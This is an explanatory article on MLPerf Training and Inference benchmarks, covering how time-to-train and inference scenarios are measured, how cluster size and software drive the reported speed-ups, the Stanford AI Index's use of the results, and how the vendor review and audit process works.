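# Using MLPerf benchmark results to measure progress in AI hardware and training speed

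## What do MLPerf Training and MLPerf Inference measure?

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks for how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality. MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model. MLCommons, an engineering consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, maintains both. The first Training benchmarks appeared in 2018, and the first Inference results followed in October 2019. MLCommons also runs smaller suites for phones, cars, data storage and other uses.

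Results come out in dated, numbered rounds, about two a year for Training. The newest are Training v6.1 (16 November 2026) and Inference v6.1 (September 2026). Submitters are companies or institutions that run the benchmark on a system and send in the result. Most sell chips, servers or cloud computing. They test whole systems, from a single server to clusters of about 10,000 accelerators. Accelerators are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training or running a model, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs. In Training v6.1, Google (2026) published ten results, some on its own TPUs and some on NVIDIA's GPUs.

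### Why the benchmark times a whole training run

Every accelerator's specification sheet lists its peak FLOP/s, the most arithmetic operations it can do per second. Real training runs fall short of that peak by very different amounts, so two chips with the same peak can take very different amounts of time to finish the same job. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) examined the best entries in an earlier training-speed contest. Some underused the Tensor Cores, the parts of an NVIDIA chip built for multiplying matrices, by as much as a factor of ten. Training spread over many machines often spent more than half its time on communication between them.

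Throughput, the amount of work a system completes per second, is closer to real use but can still overstate gains in training speed. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) explained in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* that some changes that raise throughput, such as coarser number formats or larger batches, can also make the model learn less from each example. A batch is the set of examples a system processes before each update of the model's weights. In their example, ResNet-50, a network that labels photographs, needed some 64 passes over the data to reach its target accuracy with batches of about 4,000 images. With batches of 16,000 it could need more than 80, which raised the total computation by 30%. Large batches still help on big clusters because they keep more chips busy, but the gain is smaller than the increase in images per second suggests.

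MLPerf Training measures time to train, which is the wall-clock time a system needs to train a model to a set accuracy or loss, called the quality target.

### One Training result, step by step

Each workload starts from a reference that consists of a specified model, a public dataset and working code. The code defines the task and is not optimized for speed or intended for competitive runs. The first round's image test required training one exact version of ResNet-50 on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a standard photo collection. At least five variants of ResNet-50 were in use at the time, and earlier speed claims had often compared different ones.

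The quality target for that test was 74.9% accuracy on images held back from training. Mattson and colleagues chose targets near the best known results, partly because a shortcut's harm may only show late in training and early training is noisy. For language models, the target is usually a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts held-back text.

Under the rules that Mattson and colleagues set out, timing starts when the system first touches any training or validation data and stops when the model reaches the target on the validation data. The measured time excludes starting up the cluster, converting the dataset to a convenient file format, and up to 20 minutes of building and compiling the model. Excluding those 20 minutes is sensible because they would be negligible in a commercial run lasting weeks but could make up most of the total on a small public dataset. However, many of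 the fastest current times are under ten minutes, less than half the 20 minutes that can be excluded.

MLPerf requires several training runs because training time varies by chance. The initial weights are random, the data arrive in random order, and the order in which chips add numbers changes the rounding. The original rules required five runs for vision tasks and ten for everything else. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. If five runs took 10.0, 10.2, 10.3, 10.5 and 11.6 minutes, the published result would be the mean of the middle three, 10.3 minutes. For Llama 3.1 405B, a very large Meta language model that is expensive to run, MLCommons requires only three runs and reports the median, which is the one left after dropping the fastest and slowest. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* puts the remaining noise very roughly at plus or minus 2.5% for imaging tests and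 5% for the others, so a 3% lead on a language model is within the noise.

The published time also depends heavily on how many accelerators the submitter used. A fairer measure of effort is accelerator-minutes, the number of accelerators multiplied by the time to train in minutes. One workload is DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In Training v6.0, of June 2026, 8,192 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips finished it in 2.02 minutes, or about 16,500 accelerator-minutes. In v6.1, 1,024 chips of the same type took 8.03 minutes, according to NVIDIA (2026), or about 8,200 accelerator-minutes. The larger cluster was about four times as fast but used about twice the chip time. The two entries are five months apart, so newer software may explain part of the difference. Results list the hardware but no common price, so price-performance, meaning computing performance per dollar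 of hardware, has to come from another source.

### What submitters may change

Submitters choose between two divisions. Entries in the Closed division must use a model mathematically equivalent to the reference, with the same data processing and training procedure, so that differences in time come from the hardware and the software that drives it. Entries in the Open division may change the model or the training method but must keep the dataset and the quality measure. Closed results show only part of the progress in AI because the division is designed to exclude most algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same model quality with less computation through better models, data or training methods.

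Submitters of closed entries can still change some settings. A cluster of 5,000 chips cannot use the same batch size as a single server, and a different batch size requires a different learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights. The 2019 rules let submitters adjust both, along with a short list of settings specific to each model. Submitters could also borrow a rival's settings during the review period and resubmit, so smaller entrants did not have to run a large search for good settings themselves.

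The rules for the newer language models vary with the cost of a run. For GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, MLCommons (2026) lets submitters change the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up, when the learning rate rises at the start of training. For Llama 3.1 405B, it bans hyperparameter searching and borrowing, fixes most settings and supplies formulas for the rest. For DeepSeek-V3, the batch must contain at least 15,360 text sequences, close to the peak that DeepSeek itself used, and the learning rate must grow with the square root of the batch size.

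MLCommons also guards against tuning that makes a model learn suspiciously fast. If an entry reaches the target in fewer passes over the data than the reference code needs with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts the entry's time to match the expected number of passes.

Every result also carries an availability label:

- *Available* systems contain only parts that a customer can buy or rent in the cloud. The 2019 rules also required versioned, supported software, to discourage code written only for the benchmark.
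- *Preview* systems are not yet on sale but must qualify as available by the next round. The 2019 rules allowed 60 days if that was later.
- *Research* systems include prototypes and hardware for internal use. Under the 2019 rules the label also covered ordinary products assembled at a scale that nobody could yet buy.

A record in the preview or research category shows what a vendor can build, which may be months ahead of what anyone else can use.

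### How Inference differs

An Inference test starts with a trained model. The reference weights are 32-bit numbers, and a submitter may convert them to a more compact format that runs faster but can lose accuracy. To limit that loss, *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) sets a minimum accuracy for each model, in most cases 99% of the 32-bit version's accuracy. The 32-bit version of ResNet-50 labels 76.456% of the test images correctly, so an entry has to get about 75.7% right. The suite also has Closed and Open divisions, and only Open entries may change the model or aim for a different accuracy.

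Inference speed depends on how requests arrive, so MLPerf tests it in separate scenarios. In the offline scenario, all the inputs are ready at once, as when a company sorts a photo archive overnight, and the score is throughput in samples or tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. In the server scenario, queries arrive one at a time at random intervals, as they would from users of a translation website, and the score is the highest rate of queries the system can sustain within a latency limit. The same machine usually scores lower in this scenario than offline because the limit leaves less time to collect queries into large, efficient batches. The original suite also had two scenarios for devices such as phones and cars, one of which scored the response time that 90% of queries stay under.

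The interactive scenario is a stricter version of the server test for applications where people read a reply as the model generates it. For language models, it limits the wait for the first token and sets a minimum rate for the tokens that follow. Inference v6.0, released in April 2026, added this scenario for DeepSeek-R1, a model that generates long chains of reasoning before it answers. According to NVIDIA, the new limits require a minimum token rate five times as high as before and a first token 1.3 times faster.

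No single number therefore describes a system's inference speed, and the size of the system matters as much as it does in training. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported that a cluster of 512 AMD chips led the DeepSeek-R1 test in both the offline and server scenarios. NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 entries had 288 chips, so that lead alone cannot show which company's chip is faster.

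MLCommons has since added a separate suite, MLPerf Endpoints, whose first results date from November 2026. It tests AI agents on coding and office tasks and checks that they complete the work. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) compares systems by tokens per second per watt at a fixed response speed of 50 tokens per second for each user.

### The current workloads, and why they change

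MLPerf Training v6.0 had seven workloads. The table gives the fastest time on each, as listed by NVIDIA. All seven times came from systems using NVIDIA chips. GPU-hours are the number of accelerators multiplied by the time in minutes, divided by 60.

| Workload in v6.0 | Task | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours | In v6.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Language model pretraining | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 | Yes |
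| Llama 3.1 405B | Language model pretraining | 8,192 | 7.07 | 965 | No |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Language model pretraining | 512 | 7.43 | 63 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language model pretraining | 1,024 | 4.46 | 76 | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Fine-tuning a language model | 512 | 0.4 | 3.4 | Yes |
| FLUX.1 | Image generation | 512 | 17.1 | 146 | Yes |
| DLRM-dcnv2 | Recommending products or content | 64 | 0.67 | 0.7 | No (DLRMv4 instead) |

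Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The v6.1 round kept five of these workloads, replaced the recommendation model with a newer one, and added a test of reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5 397B, a language model from China. In that test, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. NVIDIA's fastest entry took 10.44 minutes on 1,024 chips.

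MLPerf Inference v6.0 added GPT-OSS 120B, which MLCommons (2026) chose for its strength in mathematics, science and coding. It joined older tests such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 2 70B. The autumn round kept all three, and Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports new tests of agents on small local devices and of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

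MLCommons replaces workloads mainly because the field stops using the models. BERT, a language model from 2018, stayed in the Training suite until Llama 3.1 8B replaced it in late 2025. By then, according to AMD, BERT was obsolete compared with modern language models. Llama 3.1 405B replaced GPT-3 because GPT-3 lacked design changes that newer models shared. MLCommons added DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B because developers were moving to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. MLCommons has also sometimes replaced a workload because the test itself was poor. The first recommendation workload used a dataset small enough to fit entirely in memory, unlike the data in any commercial system.

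MLCommons replaces workloads to keep the suite current, so a chart of MLPerf progress over eight years has to combine short series of results. None of the seven workloads from 2018 was still in use by mid-2025, and Llama 3.1 405B was used only from June 2025 to June 2026. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between results on the same benchmark and scenario, from versions that MLCommons has declared compatible.

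### How small a part of real training a benchmark run is

Meta took about 90 days to train Llama 3.1 405B. The fastest entry for that model in MLPerf Training v6.0 took 7.07 minutes, about 1/18,000 of that time. Newer chips account for a little of the gap, but nearly all of it arises because the benchmark covers only a small and unusual part of training.

The Llama 3.1 405B training benchmark starts from Meta's finished model. MLCommons first tried a checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) from early in training, but results from there varied too much from run to run. Training the finished model further on the benchmark's text would not have improved it, so the designers replaced its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, with one that has a quarter of the vocabulary. The model then has to relearn how text maps onto tokens, and the clock stops when its log perplexity, a form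 of loss, falls to 5.6. That level of uncertainty is equivalent to picking the next token from about 270 equally likely ones. The old GPT-3 workload stopped at 2.69, equivalent to about 15, though the different tokenizers make this a loose comparison. The run ends when the model has only partly recovered from the tokenizer change and is still far worse than the one Meta released.

DeepSeek-V3 also starts from published weights with a different tokenizer, and the change at first sends too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. MLCommons (2026) reports that in early trials this imbalance lasted for about half of the benchmark run, which it describes as "only a small slice" of full training. MLCommons therefore trained the checkpoint for 50 more steps before giving it to submitters, so that more than 98% of the timed run is balanced. The target is a loss of 3.6. Llama 3.1 8B starts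 from random weights and stops at a loss of 3.3, so it covers the early part of a real training run.

DeepSeek's technical report puts pretraining at about 2.66 million GPU-hours on the H800, an older NVIDIA chip made for the Chinese market. The 2.02-minute benchmark run used 276 GPU-hours, about 0.01% as many. The newer chips are much faster, but even if each did the work of ten H800s, the run would equal only about 0.1% of the original pretraining. NVIDIA's table of records lists the GB300 for this run, but its *MLPerf Benchmarks* page describes a DeepSeek-V3 run on 8,192 of the older GB200. There were probably two runs of that size, since 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the 2.02-minute run to the cloud company CoreWeave on GB300 systems.

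A short slice of training is a reasonable way to compare machines. It keeps the test affordable, and a system that is faster over a few minutes of steady training will usually be faster over a month. But it leaves out problems specific to long runs. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, most of them from hardware faults, and a two-minute run will rarely have one. The measured time also excludes any earlier training. According to a summary on NVIDIA's site, 1,024 of its newest chips "trained the model in 4.14 minutes", but that model, DeepSeek-V3, had already been trained for 2.66 million GPU-hours before timing began.

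## What did the Stanford AI Index show with MLPerf, and what produced the speed-up?

The Stanford AI Index, a yearly report on trends in AI, used MLPerf results in its 2022 and 2023 editions to show that training was getting much faster. The best training time for image classification, for example, fell about 32-fold between December 2018 and November 2022. A large part of the speed-up came from running the tests on more accelerators. Faster chips, more compact number formats, better software and better networks accounted for the rest.

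### The AI Index's charts, edition by edition

The Stanford AI Index charted training speed before it adopted MLPerf. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) used DAWNBench, the Stanford contest that preceded MLPerf. It reported that the time needed to train an image classifier on cloud hardware fell from around three hours in late 2017 to 88 seconds by July 2019, a gain of roughly 120-fold. But 88 seconds is also the MLPerf result listed separately in a note under the chart. DAWNBench counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses (top-5 accuracy), while MLPerf counted only the first guess (top-1 accuracy). The 120-fold gain therefore seems to combine results from two different tests. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) again covered the time and cost of training on ImageNet.

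The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* based its hardware section on MLPerf. It highlighted that since 2018 the time to train an image classifier had fallen by 94.4% and the cost by 63.6%. Other tasks improved by 1.16-fold to 22-fold after they were added to the suite. Some of the small gains reflect less time in the suite, since speech recognition and image segmentation were added only in 2021.

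The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* put the speed-up since 2018 at roughly 32-fold for image classification and object detection, and noted that progress had slowed slightly. In the last year, the best time fell from 3.24 to 2.25 minutes for the heavier object-detection test, but only from 1.26 to 1.22 minutes for image segmentation. In MLPerf Inference, which the report charted from 2020 onwards, the best offline throughput more than doubled for images and language but rose only about 23% for recommendation. These throughput figures are totals for whole systems, so they can rise simply because a submitter used more chips.

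Besides the MLPerf charts, the 2023 edition had charts of the peak FLOP/s and peak FLOP/s per dollar of GPUs released since 2003. These were based on work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The hardware sections of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition use Epoch AI's data instead of MLPerf.

### Why training time fell faster than cost

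Training time fell by 94.4%, to 5.6% of the original, which made training about 18 times as fast. The cost of training fell less, to 36.4% of the original, which is a 63.6% cut or a factor of only about 2.7.

Training time can fall faster than cost because a submitter can use more chips. If ten times as many chips finish the job in a tenth of the time, the cost stays the same. Cost falls only when the job needs less chip time or when chip time gets cheaper. According to the Stanford AI Index, the top systems used about seven times as many accelerators on average in 2021 as in 2018. That is close to the 6.5-fold gap between the headline figures for speed and cost, but the match is partly coincidence because the average covers every task and the costs come from a separate series.

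The cost series shows the cheapest run each year that reached 93% accuracy on ImageNet. The AI Index described this as MLPerf's image task, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* lists a target of 75.90% for that task. The 93% matches the top-5 target in Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, which measured training cost as well as time. The cheapest and fastest runs were therefore probably different entries on different machines, so no single run achieved both the 63.6% cost reduction and the 94.4% speed-up.

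The cost reduction also depends heavily on the starting year. The AI Index put the cost at $1,112.60 in 2017 and $4.59 in 2021, which is a 242-fold fall, although it reported a 223-fold one. If the 63.6% figure comes from the same series, the 2018 cost was about $12.60, so nearly all of the fall happened between 2017 and 2018, before MLPerf had published any results.

The time figures have smaller problems. The headline gives the fall as 94.4%, but the chapter lists a fall from 6.2 minutes to 13.8 seconds, which is 27-fold, or 96.3%. VentureBeat's *Stanford report shows that ethics challenge continue to dog AI field* used the 96.3% figure. MLCommons had also raised the quality target from 74.9% in the first round to 75.9%, so the later systems did slightly more work and the true gain was a little larger.

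### How much came from more accelerators

The 2023 edition charted the number of accelerators used to produce the results. In November 2022, the mean across all entries was 211. The systems with the best times used 1,859 on average, almost nine times as many, and the largest entry used 4,216.

The number of large entries has kept growing. Nearly half of the entries in Training v5.1 ran on more than one server, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reported that the number of such entries had risen 86% in a year.

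Adding chips has diminishing returns. CoreWeave's entries for DeepSeek-V3, which MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026) includes among the submitters' own statements, show this on one type of chip in one round:

| GB300 chips | Minutes | Accelerator-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,300 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,700 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,500 |

The first doubling of chips made training 1.79 times as fast, but the second made it only 1.53 times as fast. Overall, four times the chips gave 2.7 times the speed, a scaling efficiency (speed-up divided by the increase in chips) of 69%. CoreWeave called this "near-linear scaling". Cisco reported 76–80% when it doubled its clusters on smaller language models. On Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA reported 85% for a tenfold increase, from 512 to 5,120 chips.

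Large clusters lose efficiency partly because the chips have to wait for each other. In each training step, every chip does its share of the calculation and then exchanges results with the others, so the slowest chip delays the rest. The speed of the network also matters. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) describes how Microsoft trained Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 chips. Each chip could exchange data at 1,800 gigabytes per second within its rack but only 100 gigabytes per second with other racks. The engineers kept the most urgent exchanges inside the racks and ran most of the remaining traffic while the chips were computing. Traffic between racks then added only about 0.02 seconds to a step of 1.27 seconds.

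Microsoft also reported 99.8% efficiency when it went from 7,168 to 8,192 chips, but this was weak scaling, which keeps the work per chip constant. Each step took about as long and processed more text. However, a model trained with larger batches usually needs more text in total to reach the quality target. If the submitter keeps the batch size the same instead, each chip has less to compute per step and communication takes up more of the time. Larger clusters therefore tend to use more accelerator-minutes either way.

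HPE's entries in the Open division show how much batch size can affect training time. HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack, which holds 72 GB300 chips. Shortening the warm-up to 150 steps cut the time from 475 minutes to 158, and also using a smaller batch cut it to 50. The 50-minute run used at most 3,600 accelerator-minutes, about a sixteenth as many as Microsoft's record run.

### Two examples from v5.1 and v6.0

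The Llama 3.1 405B results separate the effect of scale from other gains. All the entries below used chips from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and the newer GB300. The v5.0 time is an estimate based on NVIDIA's reported 42% gain in performance per chip between that entry and the 2,560-chip entry.

| Round | Chips | Minutes | Accelerator-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5.0, June 2025 | 2,496 | about 27 | about 68,000 |
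| v5.1, November 2025 | 2,560 | 18.79 | 48,100 |
| v5.1, November 2025 | 5,120 | 10 | 51,200 |
| v6.0, June 2026 | 4,096 (GB300) | 9.77 | 40,000 |
| v6.0, June 2026 | 8,192 (GB200) | 7.07 | 57,900 |

From MLPerf v5.0 to v5.1, the best training time improved 2.7-fold. New number formats and software made each chip 1.42 times as productive, and doubling the cluster from 2,560 to 5,120 chips made training 1.88 times as fast. Multiplied together, these two gains come to about 2.7.

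From v5.1 to v6.0, the best time fell another 29%, from 10 minutes to 7.07, using 60% more chips. Perfect scaling would have cut the time to 6.25 minutes, so accelerator-minutes rose by about 13%. The new record therefore came from a larger cluster, not from more efficient chips or software. NVIDIA's 10-minute figure looks rounded, so the true rise in accelerator-minutes could be anywhere from about 8% to 19%.

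A less well-known v6.0 result was better evidence of technical progress. CoreWeave finished in 9.77 minutes on 4,096 GB300 chips, slightly faster than the v5.1 record, and used 22% fewer accelerator-minutes.

The best time for FLUX.1, the image-generation test, instead rose from 12.5 minutes on 1,152 chips in v5.1 to 17.1 minutes on 512 chips in v6.0. Nobody submitted a v6.0 result for this test on a cluster as large as the earlier one. A chart of the best time in each round would show training getting 37% slower, even though accelerator-minutes fell by 39%, from 14,400 to about 8,800. The v6.0 entry used the newer GB300, and its smaller cluster also lost less time to communication between chips.

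Both comparisons assume that the workloads did not change between the two rounds. This is probably true, because both rounds list them under the same names and NVIDIA combines v5.1 and v6.0 results in one chart, which MLCommons' guidelines allow only for compatible versions. However, neither fact proves it for these two workloads.

The loss of efficiency at scale is even clearer with small models. In v6.0, the cloud company Lambda trained Llama 3.1 8B in 11.59 minutes on 72 GB300 chips. The fastest run of the round took 4.46 minutes on 1,024 GB200 chips. It was 2.6 times as fast but used about 5.5 times as many accelerator-minutes. The GB200 is an older chip, but that explains only part of the extra accelerator-minutes, since NVIDIA puts the GB300's advantage over it at up to 1.6-fold.

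### Faster chips, number formats and software

New chips usually arrive with new software, so comparing a new chip with an old chip's first results overstates the hardware's contribution. StatNano (2022) reported that NVIDIA's H100 was 6.7 times as fast in its first MLPerf training results as the older A100 was in its first results in 2020. Software had since made the A100 about 2.5 times as fast, and the H100 was only 2.6 times as fast as an A100 with the updated software. Software and hardware therefore contributed about equally to the 6.7-fold gain.

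Denser transistors explain only a small part of the early gains. According to BINUS University's *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (2022), a repost of a news article, denser transistors alone would have slightly more than doubled performance between the first MLPerf results and June 2021. The best results improved 6.8- to 11-fold over that period, with the help of better software, processors and system designs.

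Power also affects training speed. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, compared two NVIDIA Hopper chips, the GH200 and the H200, on the same fine-tuning test with equal numbers of chips. The GH200 systems took 30–35% longer, and KRAI attributed most of the difference to their lower power draw, about 510 watts per chip compared with about 700 for the H200.

Lower numerical precision makes chips faster because numbers with fewer bits take less circuitry to multiply and less memory to store. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated, from limited data, that chips calculate about ten times as fast with 16-bit numbers on specialised circuits as with ordinary 32-bit numbers. In MLPerf Training v5.1, NVIDIA submitted the benchmark's first runs with 4-bit numbers. Blackwell chips can process these at twice the peak rate of 8-bit numbers, and the GB300 can process them at three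 times the rate. NVIDIA switched to 8-bit numbers for the last few training steps to protect accuracy, since a run must reach the benchmark's quality target.

The gain for a whole run is much smaller than the gain in peak speed. In v5.1, NVIDIA also moved part of the attention calculation, in which a language model relates each token to the others, from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. This made the attention code up to 1.3 times as fast but sped up Llama 3.1 8B training by only 5%, because attention took up only about a fifth of the run.

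Software gains on existing chips can be large, especially for new kinds of model. NVIDIA reported that its software made the GB300 1.3 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3 within three months. One group of changes, which merged small operations and removed delays caused by the CPU, improved performance by 8% on DeepSeek-V3 and 93% on GPT-OSS 20B. In MLPerf Inference, software raised performance on DeepSeek-R1 2.7-fold in one round. NVIDIA's software had probably been far from optimal for these newer models, so such gains are unlikely to repeat every round.

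Networking's contribution to the speed-up is the hardest to isolate, because a better network mainly lets a submitter add chips with less waste. The best evidence would be results from the same chips and software on two different networks, but submitters have little reason to publish them.

### Joining results across changes of workload

In 2023, MLCommons reported that the best results were 49 times as fast as the first ones five years earlier, an average speed-up of about 2.2 times a year. The gain came from larger clusters as well as better chips and software.

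A series like this cannot run for long without a break, because MLCommons keeps replacing workloads. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, found in 2025 that the best time rises again with each new, larger workload. Submitters then reduce it until the next replacement. The best time was 0.19 minutes for image classification in 2022 and about 27 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B in June 2025, but hardware had not become slower.

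insideHPC published MLCommons' own way of putting the workloads on one chart. Each workload starts on a Moore's Law trendline, at the point where the line stood when the workload was introduced. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chart is useful for seeing whether each workload improved faster than the line. But it cannot show total progress since 2018, because every new workload starts back on the line and loses whatever lead the previous one had built up.

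A better method is to link the series through a round that contains both workloads, as statisticians do with price indexes when the basket of goods changes. Training v6.0 can serve as such a link because CoreWeave ran both Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 chips:

1. On Llama 3.1 405B, accelerator-minutes fell from about 68,000 in v5.0 to 40,000 in v6.0, a 1.7-fold gain.
2. On DeepSeek-V3, they fell from 11,300 for CoreWeave's 2,048 chips in v6.0 to about 8,200 in v6.1, where NVIDIA reported a time of 8.03 minutes on 1,024 chips of the same type. That is a 1.4-fold gain.
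3. Multiplying the two gives about 2.4-fold in 17 months.

The second step somewhat overstates the gain, because halving a cluster saves accelerator-minutes by itself. CoreWeave's results suggest a saving of around 10%, which would reduce the total to about 2.1-fold. The estimate also leaves out NVIDIA's newest chips. NVIDIA says 1,024 of them trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes.

Linking works best when the same hardware ran both workloads in the shared round, with similar software and at similar scale. It works poorly when no round contains both workloads, or when they stress different parts of the machine. Recommendation and language are an example, because their inference throughput grew at different rates after 2020. Errors also multiply with each link. Software for a new workload tends to improve fastest at the start, so a chain made only of short, early series will overstate long-run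 progress. This is a serious problem for any chain built from the recent language-model tests, since Llama 3.1 405B stayed in the suite for only one year.

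## How reliable are results that vendors submit themselves?

A published MLPerf result is usually a sound measurement of the system that produced it. Submitters run the tests themselves, but they must submit their code and logs, which competitors can check before publication. The results are less reliable for tracking progress across the whole field, because companies choose which chips, workloads and system sizes to enter, and missing entries can distort a trend.

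### From registration to publication

A 2024 version of MLCommons' submission rules requires submitters to register and start attending meetings at least eight weeks before the deadline. Each entry must include a description of the hardware and software, the benchmark code, the scripts that start the runs, and the result logs. For Inference, the logs must come from MLCommons' own load generator, which sends the queries and times the replies. MLCommons releases the generator's random seeds only a week before the deadline, which makes it harder to prepare for a particular order of queries.

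For systems in the "available" category, outsiders must be able to get all the software they need to reproduce the result. Preview and research entries may use private software, so outsiders cannot check them as easily.

The review then takes about four weeks:

1. In the first week, all submitters can see each other's results and code. Each must review at least one other company's submission. An objection has to cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break.
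2. In the second week, the accused company responds, and a committee of submitters and MLCommons officials decides. If the committee cannot agree, each submitting organisation gets one vote.
3. In the third week, companies correct their code and can still withdraw some or all of their results.
4. In the fourth week, MLCommons publishes all the remaining results and code at once.

Companies may vote on objections to their own entries. The rules justify this by a "balance of interests", since competitors vote too. AMD's and NVIDIA's engineers can read each other's code and have a strong commercial reason to find violations in it.

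The balance is weaker when many of the voters sell systems with the same chips. Koparkar counts 20 organisations that submitted on NVIDIA's platform in Training v6.1. The previous round had 24 submitters in all, so NVIDIA and its partners probably hold a majority. The partners compete with each other, but they all benefit if NVIDIA's chips look fast. Outsiders cannot check how the committee handled a dispute, because its deliberations are confidential.

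### Compliance tests and audits

Submitters of closed inference entries must also run compliance tests, which check for violations of some rules. In the 2024 version, ResNet-50 had three tests and Llama 2 70B had one. Two other generative models, GPT-J and Stable Diffusion XL, had none.

Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* describes the audit procedure as of 2022. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and connects remotely to the submitter's machine for at least four hours, and sometimes several days. The auditor checks that the hardware and software match the entry, then picks any of the submitted tests for the submitter to rerun. The new speed should be within about 2% of the original.

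The auditor also checks whether the submitter has cheated by storing answers in advance. The auditor can ask the submitter to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. The damaged model should run about as fast as before but give bad answers. If the answers stay good, the software is probably returning stored ones. Submitters could also cheat with software that recognises the benchmark and speeds up only that, so they have to show that their optimisations also work on other models.

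These checks can catch a false number. But the submitter's experts set up the machine and guide the rerun, so passing the audit does not show that an ordinary customer would get the same speed.

### Corrections after publication

Any MLCommons member can object to a published result. A committee of at least four MLPerf chairs screens the objection and, if it has merit, appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest. An objection can succeed if the entry broke the rules and fixing the violations would reduce its performance by more than 5% in total. During the earlier review, the committee can waive problems that affect performance by less than 2%.

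Errors of this size matter when two chips are nearly tied, but they barely affect a long-run trend. The linked language-model results improved about 2.1-fold in the 17 months from v5.0 to v6.1. A 5% error in either endpoint would change that to about 2.0 or 2.2.

A company that submits a preview result must also submit the system later as an available product, with equal or better performance. If it does not, MLCommons marks the preview result as invalid.

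MLCommons says on its results page that published results "are sometimes modified or invalidated" and links to a change log. It gives no examples there and does not say how often this happens, so anyone using an old result should check the log first.

Vendors also publish numbers that never went through review. MLCommons's messaging guidelines require vendors to label these as unverified, but the label covers both calculations from verified results and new measurements. CoreWeave reported a verified 441,740 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 on 68 GPUs and an unverified 6,496 tokens per second per GPU, which is just the first number divided by 68. AMD has cited new measurements that it made after a submission deadline, which are much weaker evidence.

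### Vendors choose which tests to enter

NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all claimed top results in Inference v6.0 in April 2026. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) explained why the claims were hard to compare. NVIDIA emphasised its results on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, in some cases using 288 GPUs. AMD compared eight-GPU servers and submitted no results for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text. Intel mainly promoted GPUs for workstations.

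The companies' headline gains also measured different things. NVIDIA's 2.7-fold gain on DeepSeek-R1 came from new software on the same hardware, while AMD's 3.1-fold gain on Llama 2 70B came from replacing an older chip with a newer one.

The best direct comparison comes from AMD itself. The table gives the speed of eight AMD MI355X chips relative to eight NVIDIA B200 or B300 chips.

| Workload and scenario | Relative to B200 | Relative to B300 |
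|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, offline | about 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B, server | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 119% | 104% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, offline | 111% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 115% | 82% |

AMD's chip mostly beat NVIDIA's B200 and mostly lost to the newer B300. But the table covers only workloads that AMD chose to enter. It leaves out DeepSeek-R1, where NVIDIA posted some of its strongest results.

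AMD entered the DeepSeek-R1 benchmark in the next round, in September, and its 512-chip cluster took the lead. AMD had used the same type of chip in April. A chart of the best throughput would therefore mix the effects of AMD's entry and its larger cluster with any real improvement in the technology.

Inference v6.0 had no results for Ironwood, Google's latest TPU at the time, or from Cerebras, which specialises in inference chips. Google entered Ironwood in Training v6.1 in November, but training results are a poor guide to how fast a chip serves users.

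When the fastest system is missing from the results, the effect depends on which rounds it misses. Suppose it would score 100, 150 and 225 in three successive rounds, a gain of 50% each time. If its maker skips the middle round and the next-best system scores 120, the chart shows a gain of 20% followed by one of 88%, though the total gain is still right. If the maker skips the last round instead, the chart understates the total gain. If the maker never enters, the chart is too low in every round, but the growth rate can still be right if the fastest system's percentage lead stays the same.

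When a company skips a test it would lose, the average across entries rises but the best result stays the same. Withdrawing a losing result has the same effect, and submitters can see their rivals' scores for more than two weeks before they have to decide whether to withdraw. A chart of best results is therefore safer than a chart of averages.

### Many tests have few rivals to NVIDIA

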